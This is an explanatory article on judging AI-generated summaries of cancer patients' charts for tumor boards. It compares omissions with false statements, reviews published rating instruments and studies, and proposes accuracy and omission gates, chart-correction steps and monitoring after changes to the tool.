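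The staff at Guy's and St Thomas' seemed to tolerate omissions better than errors. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* reports that missing information lowered their ratings moderately, while apparent dosing errors reduced the overall rating to 2 out of 5. This is weak evidence, because the apparent dosing errors turned out to result from medication data missing from the model's input.

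Software developers can reduce omissions by telling the model what to include. When Blondeel and colleagues replaced a generic prompt with one that asked for details such as dated biomarkers, lines of treatment and responses, recall of the most important facts rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Longer summaries contain more claims that could be wrong, but better coverage does not necessarily make each claim less reliable. In the Careology data, completeness and faithfulness had a positive correlation of 0.26, so more complete summaries tended to be slightly more faithful. This does not support the paper's interpretation of the result as a possible trade-off.

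Editing can make omissions worse. JUCM describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote notes by hand and also edited AI drafts for the same 50 cases. On average, the edited notes scored higher for completeness (4.23 out of 5) than the handwritten notes (4.03) but lower than the unedited drafts (4.34), evidently because the physicians had removed some details that the evaluators valued.

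An omission is a failure of content and should be judged as a false statement is, by whether it could change the decision. If the board is considering more radiation, a missing record of chest radiation deserves as much weight as a false one, and both matter more than a clumsy paragraph.

### What oncologists' overall ratings follow

Oncologists appear to prefer accuracy to coverage. Yim and colleagues calculated how closely the overall ratings in their study followed hand-graded precision and recall.

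| Board and type of correlation | Overall rating and precision | Overall rating and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular, Pearson | 0.649 | 0.429 |
| Molecular, Spearman | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| Molecular, Kendall | 0.280 | 0.279 |
| Molecular, average | 0.425 | 0.353 |
| Stanford, Pearson | 0.670 | 0.411 |
| Stanford, Spearman | 0.557 | 0.346 |
| Stanford, Kendall | 0.513 | 0.306 |
| Stanford, average | 0.580 | 0.355 |

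Yim and colleagues conclude that precision mattered much more than recall to these physicians. The Stanford results support this on all three measures. The molecular board's results are less convincing, because precision has an advantage only on the Pearson correlation, which a few unusually bad summaries can strongly affect. Precision and recall are practically tied on Spearman and Kendall, which use only the order of the scores.

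The method may also partly explain the result. The oncologists rated the summaries while also grading facts, so they had just been looking for hallucinations. Recall was measured against a single reference summary, and oncologists disagree about what belongs in a summary. If a summary left out a reference fact that the rater considered unimportant, recall fell, but the rater had no reason to give a lower rating.

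Even a clear preference for precision would not show that omissions are safer. Raters can deduct points only for problems they notice, and omissions are hard to notice. So low correlations with recall could mean either that the missing facts did not matter or that the oncologists overlooked them.

In one published example, an oncologist's reference summary for a man with surgically removed lung cancer listed mild coronary artery disease, high cholesterol, his smoking history in pack-years and a normal bronchoscopy. Gemini's summary omitted all four, and the oncologist still gave it 5 out of 5 for completeness. The omitted details may have been irrelevant to the board's question of whether he needed treatment after surgery, but the rating alone doesn't show whether the oncologist had considered them.

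High accuracy ratings have the same weakness, since the summary with the conflicting lung lobe received full marks. Yim and colleagues also did not track patient outcomes. Their ratings show what oncologists like in a summary, which is useful for designing one but does not replace checking it against the chart.

### Comparison with clinicians' summaries

Another objection is that strict standards for AI could leave patients worse off if the alternative is a less accurate summary by a clinician. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes the largest comparison that supports this objection, a study of 1,294 real hospital stays. Researchers used a summary by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, for half of the stays and the clinician's original for the other half. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries judged them without knowing which ones AI had written.

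The doctors would have signed 92% of the AI summaries with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. They also rated the AI summaries higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. Yesil (2026) reports results on the potential harm from missing or incorrect information in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*.

| Share scoring 3 or higher for potential harm | AI summaries | Clinicians' summaries |
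|---|---|---|
| Clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Requested actions and plans after discharge | 26.8% | 51.5% |

These are large differences, but the harm score combines missing and incorrect information. The AI summaries could have scored better because they left out less, even if they contained at least as many false statements as the clinicians' summaries. Imperial College London acknowledges that some of the AI summaries contained incorrect information. The patients also had a median stay of only three days, so the model had far less material to combine than it would for a typical tumor board case.

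The approval rate is also a poor measure of safety. If 92% of the AI summaries were acceptable with minor changes and 26.2% scored 3 or higher for harm, then at least 18% were in both groups. Some of those minor changes may have corrected the harmful passage, but in practice a doctor would have to notice the passage to correct it.

A reader can't judge the facts in a single AI summary by its tone, even though the AI summaries in the London study did better on both polish and accuracy. That study compared two groups of writers, and a difference between the groups does not show that the clearer summaries within either group were more accurate.

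In other comparisons, human-written documentation has done better. *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT-4o in critical clinical dimensions* (2026) compared medical histories for 20 young patients with knee problems. The model worked from transcripts of the consultations, and the human-written histories did better in a blinded assessment. A study this small, in one specialty, cannot outweigh the London results, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the task and the source material.

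A cancer center should therefore judge AI summaries and its own clinicians' summaries of similar patients by the same standard. A wrong gene variant is as dangerous in a clinician's summary as in a model's. The London results are a reason to consider AI drafts because the drafts had lower harm scores. The case for using them would have been much weaker if they had scored better only for clarity and tone.

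## Scoring a summary and deciding whether it may be used

A cancer center that holds all its summaries to one standard needs rules that reviewers can apply. The rules have to separate dangerous errors from trivial ones, because few long summaries will be free of errors.

### Grading severity

Asgari and colleagues classed an error in GPT-4's consultation notes as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as minor otherwise. They found that 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. They then placed the major errors in a risk matrix, which combines the harm an error could do with how often it occurs. "Major" has a narrower meaning in the matrix, so "critical" is a clearer word for any error that could change diagnosis or management.

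For physical harm to one patient, the matrix has four levels, and a fifth covers the worst harm to several patients:

- Minor: a slight injury with quick recovery, or inconvenience.
- Significant: a minor injury with slow recovery.
- Considerable: a severe injury with quick recovery.
- Major: death or permanent, life-changing incapacity.
- Catastrophic: death or permanent incapacity for more than one patient.

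Asgari and colleagues give each combination of harm and frequency a risk score from 1 to 5. Each percentage is the share of notes that contain the error.

| Frequency | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 90%) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (60–90%) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (10–60%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (1–10%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
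| Very low (under 1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The safety report for the *Core Information Standard* of the NHS, England's public health service, uses the same matrix and explains the scores. A risk of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the organization must remove or control it. A 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth, and a 1 needs no action.

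The summary of the invented lung cancer case contained three errors. Suppose an audit finds errors like these in 2%, 5% and 15% of a hospital's summaries. These rates are also invented.

| Error | Possible result | Harm | Frequency | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR exon 19 deletion instead of exon 20 insertion | The patient gets a drug that does not control the cancer | Major | 2% | 3 |
| Adrenal metastasis described as "biopsy-proven" | Doctors treat a nodule that may be benign | Considerable | 5% | 2 |
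| Treatment start date one week early | Confusion about the timeline | Minor | 15% | 2 |

The harm from the adrenal error depends on the rest of the chart. This patient already has stage IV disease because of the cancer cells around the lung. In a patient with no other sign of spread, a falsely reported metastasis could rule out surgery that might cure the cancer. The harm would then be major, and the risk score would be 3.

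The score for the gene variant also depends on how the hospital counts patients. If the hospital produces 2,000 summaries a year, a 2% error rate means 40 patients a year whose summaries give the wrong variant. Several of them could be seriously harmed, which would make the harm catastrophic and raise the score from 3 (undesirable) to 4 (unacceptable).

The matrix can help a hospital decide whether to keep using a tool, but not whether a single summary is safe. Once a reviewer has found the wrong variant in a summary, only the possible harm matters, however rare the error is.

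*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* has a simpler test for single errors. A grader marks an error "critical" if the next clinician would plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safeguard or creates a hidden risk, such as a missing allergy. An error that only weakens the note as a record is "supporting", and anything else is "peripheral".

The wrong gene variant is critical because it could change the choice of drug. "Biopsy-proven" is also critical, because clinicians are unlikely to order a biopsy they think has already been done. The start date is at most supporting, unless someone uses it to schedule the next infusion.

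Under the study's rules, graders who are torn between two severity grades choose the lower one. That makes sense in research, where inflated grades would distort the results. A hospital deciding whether to release a summary should choose the higher grade, because an unnecessary check takes only a few minutes and a missed critical error could do much more harm.

### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose reviewers score two other summaries of the same case on a scale of 1 to 5. Summary A is polished but names the wrong EGFR variant, while Summary B is accurate but clumsily written.

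| Quality | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 5 |
| Completeness | 5 | 4 |
| Clarity | 5 | 3 |
| Organization | 5 | 3 |
| Concision | 5 | 3 |
| Equal average | 4.4 | 3.6 |

If every quality counts equally, a dangerous summary can outscore a safer one. Published studies use equally weighted totals. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, physicians scored nine qualities from 1 to 5, including accuracy and freedom from hallucinations, and added up the scores. A note with the lowest score on those two and full marks on the rest would still get 37 out of 45.

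*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* used a similar scale with ten qualities and a maximum total of 50. Five of the seven products it tested had median totals of at least 45.5. A note that scored 1 for accuracy and 5 for every other quality would total 46, so a total in that range does not show that a note is accurate.

A weighted average gives accuracy more influence. If accuracy has weight w and the other four qualities share the rest equally, the scores are:

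A = 2w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 3w

B = 5w + 3.25(1 − w) = 3.25 + 1.75w

The scores are equal when w = 1.75 ÷ 4.75, or about 0.37, and B scores higher when accuracy carries more weight than that. At 60%, A scores 3.2 and B scores 4.3, which is the right order. But if the hospital accepts any summary that scores at least 3, A still passes with the wrong gene variant.

If the hospital raised the cut-off to 4, it would reject A and accept B, but it would also reject an accurate summary that needs only rewriting, with scores of 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 and a weighted average of 3.9. Any average lets good scores make up for bad ones, so changing the weights or the cut-off only changes which summaries get the wrong result.

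*OpenMTB-Audit* has the same limitation, although its weights reflect clinical risk. It rates language models on a safety scale from 0 to 100 and gives the largest weight, 30%, to wrongly approving an unsupported therapy. A model that approved half of the unsupported therapies would lose 15 points on that component, but could offset part of that loss by doing well on other components.

Strict ranking compares accuracy first and uses the other qualities only to break ties, so it puts B ahead of A. However, it would also put a perfectly accurate summary that omits half the treatment history ahead of a complete one with a start date off by a week. Ranking also always produces a winner, even if both summaries are unsafe.

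An accuracy gate rejects any summary that contains a critical factual error, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can then compare the remaining summaries by their average scores.

| Rule | Summary A | Summary B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average, cut-off 3 | 4.4 | 3.6 | Both pass, and A ranks first |
| 60% weight on accuracy, cut-off 3 | 3.2 | 4.3 | Both pass, and B ranks first |
| Strict ranking | 2 for accuracy | 5 for accuracy | B ranks first, but neither passes or fails |
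| Accuracy gate | Critical error | No critical error | Only B passes |

### Accuracy in PDSQI-9 and QUEST

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents PDSQI-9, a scoring form that researchers at the University of Wisconsin, Epic and other institutions designed for AI summaries of several notes. It has nine items, including accuracy, thoroughness, organization and stigmatizing language, and defines each score in words. For accuracy, the definitions are roughly:

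- 5: every statement traces back to the notes.
- 4: a statement has the wrong source or timing, but the diagnosis and treatment are right.
- 3: a statement comes from a note but has the wrong context or level of detail.
- 2: there is one major error, with an obvious falsification or fabrication.
- 1: there are several major errors of this kind.

Summary A's wrong variant fits a score of 2, and a start date that is a week early fits a 4. But a 3 can include the wrong level of detail in a diagnosis or treatment. In oncology that error may be critical, as when "EGFR-mutated" replaces the exact variant. The decision to use a summary should therefore depend on its individual errors rather than on a cut-off such as "at least 3 for accuracy".

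The score is also hard to rely on in practice. When seven physicians tested the form, their agreement on accuracy was only 0.394, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed much better on concision (0.663) and citations (0.765). The median accuracy score was 5, even though half of the summaries came from weaker models instructed to make errors. Those models may have made fewer errors than intended, or the physicians may have missed some.

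The scores for accuracy, thoroughness and ease of understanding mostly varied independently. This is a good reason to report them separately, although the way the researchers made the summaries may have exaggerated the scores' independence. They gave GPT-4o random combinations of good and bad instructions, so a summary could be deliberately inaccurate but well organized.

QUEST is a broader framework for judging medical language models. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) derived it from a review of 142 studies. It covers 17 qualities in five groups. Accuracy belongs to "quality of information", fabrication to "safety and harm", and clarity to "expression style and persona". Evaluators report a mean or median for each quality, so good style cannot raise the accuracy score.

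QUEST does not specify a minimum score, however. In an example about emergency notes, Tam and colleagues call accuracy "paramount" but let the hospital decide what to do with the results. Averaging across evaluators can also hide an error. If six of the seven evaluators in their example gave a summary 5 for accuracy and the seventh gave it 2 after noticing the wrong gene variant, the median would be 5 and the mean about 4.6. A discussion before the final scoring might reveal the error. With a gate, one confirmed critical error would block the summary, however many evaluators missed it.

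The rating form in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* also asks clinicians to write down which factual errors and important omissions they found. A reviewer can check those answers against the chart and grade their severity, which a score alone would not allow.

### What an accuracy gate costs

Requiring summaries to pass an automatic accuracy checker will block some good ones. Suppose a checker passes 93% of correct claims and its mistakes are independent. A summary with 20 claims, all correct, would then have a 77% chance of having at least one wrongly flagged. If only six of the claims are important enough to block release, the chance of wrongly blocking the summary is 35%, which is still too high for automatic rejection. A person should compare each flagged claim with the chart before rejecting the summary.

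The result also depends on how strictly reviewers grade severity. If the hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' notes were spread independently, about 17% of the notes would fail a gate for critical hallucinations, and about 35% would fail if reviewers treated every hallucination as critical.

A cancer center can reduce this variation by listing in advance the facts that count as critical unless a reviewer explains why they don't. The list should include the tumor type, stage, metastasis, biomarkers that guide treatment, past and current cancer therapy, reasons for stopping a drug, and allergies. The board's question may make other facts critical. A drug's start date would not normally be on the list, but it would be if the drug is given for a limited time, as osimertinib is after surgery.

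The most serious drawback is pressure to leave out uncertain facts. A model or clinician can avoid overstating the adrenal finding by not mentioning the nodule. At the extreme, a summary that says only "Lung adenocarcinoma, stage IV" would pass the accuracy gate but be nearly useless to a tumor board.

Two of Asgari and colleagues' experiments show how an accuracy gate can favor the wrong version of a tool. Each produced 25 notes.

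| Experiment | Critical hallucinations | Critical omissions | Notes certain to pass an accuracy gate | Notes certain to pass both gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

The last two columns assume the worst case, in which every error is in a different note. The version in experiment 8 looks slightly better on accuracy alone, but it left out ten facts that could have changed a patient's care, while the version in experiment 11 left out none.

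Across all 18 experiments, critical omissions outnumbered critical hallucinations by 286 to 84. An accuracy gate would have missed all 286.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* found even larger gaps in models' answers about cancer cases. During the initial work-up, the models omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and got only 0.3% wrong. At staging, some models had the opposite problem, and GPT-5.1's decision error rate was 29.4%. These were clinical answers, not summaries, but they suggest the more common type of error can change with the stage of care.

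### A gate for critical omissions

A summary fails the omission gate if it lacks a fact the reader needs for the decision. The reviewer checks the summary against the list of these facts. For each one, the summary must give the result, describe it as uncertain, or state that the chart has no result.

Checking for omissions as well as accuracy removes the advantage of leaving out uncertain facts. If the adrenal nodule is on the list of required facts, a summary that omits it fails the omission gate, and one that calls it a proven metastasis fails the accuracy gate. A summary that says "Left adrenal nodule suspicious for metastasis, no biopsy" passes both.

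Developers can include this kind of wording in the instructions. In experiment 8, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to label each medical problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. Similar labels in an oncology summary would also help reviewers spot a suspicion reported as fact.

PDSQI-9 offers a workable definition of a critical omission, which it calls "pertinent": missing information that would prompt an immediate or future action. A "potentially pertinent" omission is information that would be useful but does not affect the current task. For example, leaving out a specialist's request that a family doctor order a bone density scan is pertinent, but if the specialist has already ordered the scan, leaving it out is only potentially pertinent. A thoroughness score of 3 or less means at least one pertinent omission, so a center that uses the form can require at least 4. Summary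 B, which scored 4 for completeness, would pass.

Reviewers will still disagree about what is important. *CARE* sets separate limits for hallucinations and omissions and checks them against two clinicians' labels. On one set of notes written from medical conversations, the measured omission loss was 6.7% using one clinician's labels and 21.0% using the other's, so the same system would meet a 10% limit under the first set of labels and fail it under the second. Two clinicians should therefore agree on a list of needed facts for each common type of case, then add items for the individual patient.

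### Release, correct or reject

Both gates lead to one of three decisions:

| Result of the check | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No critical error or omission | Release | Fix minor errors and unclear wording, then sign |
| A critical problem that the chart can settle | Correct and recheck | Correct it from the original document, then have someone else check the change |
| Missing records, another patient's data, or several critical errors | Reject | Find the cause and write a new summary from the complete chart |

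The summary with three errors needs correction, because the chart has the correct information for all three. Someone should then check the corrected wording and every claim that depends on it. If staff generate a new summary with the model instead, they have to check all of it, because it may contain different errors.

A reasonable rule is to reject a summary with three or more critical errors instead of repairing it. Oncology specialists caught only about half of planted errors, so a reviewer with a similar detection rate who finds three has probably missed about three more. The exact limit is a matter of judgment, but a reviewer who keeps finding serious errors should stop trusting the rest of the text.

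If the chart does not settle a claim, the summary should describe the conflict or the gap. When there is no time to correct a summary before a meeting, the board can work from the original reports. Summary B can go to the board after light editing, but the editor should compare the new sentences with the old ones, because editing for style can easily remove a word like "suspected".

### What the signing clinician should verify

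The clinician who signs the summary should open the original document for every critical claim, even if another reviewer or a checker has approved it. For a lung cancer patient, that usually means the pathology report with its addenda, the molecular report, the latest scan and the treatment records. The clinician should also confirm that outside documents belong to the right patient and look for results that arrived after the model wrote the summary.

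Source links in a summary can save time, but they are not proof. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* reports that Mayo Clinic reviewers liked the software's source references, but that the references had problems with link reliability and with identifying the primary source. A link to a clinic note that mentions an exon 19 deletion shows only where the claim came from, so the clinician still has to find the laboratory report.

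Checking a summary against the original documents takes time, but starting from a software draft may save enough time to make up for it. In the Mayo study, oncology fellows needed an average of 13.57 minutes less per patient to review the software's summary than to write one. They may have worked faster because they already knew some of the cases. If the saving holds for unfamiliar patients, a hospital could use part of that time for checking.

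### Correcting a false claim that is already in the chart

If a false claim has reached a signed note, correcting the summary is not enough, because other clinicians and models may still read the note. Suppose the exon 19 deletion has spread from a tumor board summary into two clinic notes and a referral letter. Staff can correct it in five steps:

1. Confirm the right result in the original laboratory report.
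2. Search the chart for the false claim, including abbreviations such as "ex19del", and list every copy.
3. Add a dated correction to each affected note, following the hospital's rules for amending records, and correct the problem list and any database fields.
4. Tell the treating team and anyone outside the hospital who received the claim.
5. Find out whether anyone chose, changed or delayed a treatment because of it.

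The correction should name the false result and the right one, for example: "The tumor board summary listed an EGFR exon 19 deletion. The genetic report of 26 January 2026 showed an exon 20 insertion." Hospitals normally keep the original text of a signed note, so a search for "exon 19 deletion" may still find the false version. A correction that contains the same words is more likely to appear beside it. Staff should then generate a test summary to see whether the model uses the corrected result.

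The hospital should also record where the error began. A wrong variant that the model introduced is a problem for the software team, while one that a clinician typed into a note is a chart error that any later summary could repeat.

### Monitoring after a change

A hospital should test a tool again after any change to its model, instructions or workflow. The table shows the effect of three changes that Asgari and colleagues made while keeping the same model, with 25 notes for each version.

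| Change | Critical hallucinations | Critical omissions |
|---|---|---|
| New template and more detailed style rules (experiments 3 and 8) | 4 to 1 | 24 to 10 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing (experiments 3 and 5) | 4 to 25 | 24 to 47 |
| Better instructions for structured output (experiments 6 and 11) | Not reported separately | 61 to 0 |

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. If two versions were equally accurate and produced five critical hallucinations between them, a split of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 would occur about 38% of the time.

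A hospital should keep a fixed set of test charts, each with a list of the facts its summary needs, and run the old and new versions of the summary tool on all of them. Changing one thing at a time lets the hospital tell what caused a difference. The set should include long charts, charts with conflicting notes or missing outside records, and cases that have caused errors before. The hospital should also add new cases over time, because developers may gradually tune the tool to the old ones.

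An LLM judge can provide an early warning. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had language models score summaries with PDSQI-9. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a reliability of 0.818 (1 is perfect) when they compared its scores with those of seven physicians. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while a physician took about ten minutes. The reliability figure is based on the median of seven runs, so scoring 100 summaries the same way would take about four hours and cost about $35.

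The reliability figure combines accuracy with qualities such as organization and concision, so it does not show how well the judge detects wrong facts. The patients also had only three to five notes each. A sudden drop in the judge's scores is a good reason to investigate, but steady scores are not enough to approve a new version. The hospital should keep the judge's model and instructions the same during a comparison, or it will not know whether the summaries or the grading changed.

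Clinicians need to check a sample of summaries against the charts before release and at regular intervals afterward. Ellis-Caleo and colleagues scored Stanford's thoracic summaries against lists of facts and continued monitoring after deployment. Useful figures to track are the share of summaries that fail each gate, the types of critical error, the share of flags that are false alarms, and the critical errors that reviewers find in signed summaries.

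Small audits can miss a serious decline. If a new version doubles the share of summaries with a critical error from 2% to 4%, an audit of 100 summaries still has a 23% chance of finding two or fewer with such an error. Testing both versions on the same charts makes a difference easier to detect. The hospital should decide in advance when to suspend the tool, such as after a risk score of 4 or the same critical error in two patients, and keep the previous version ready to restore.
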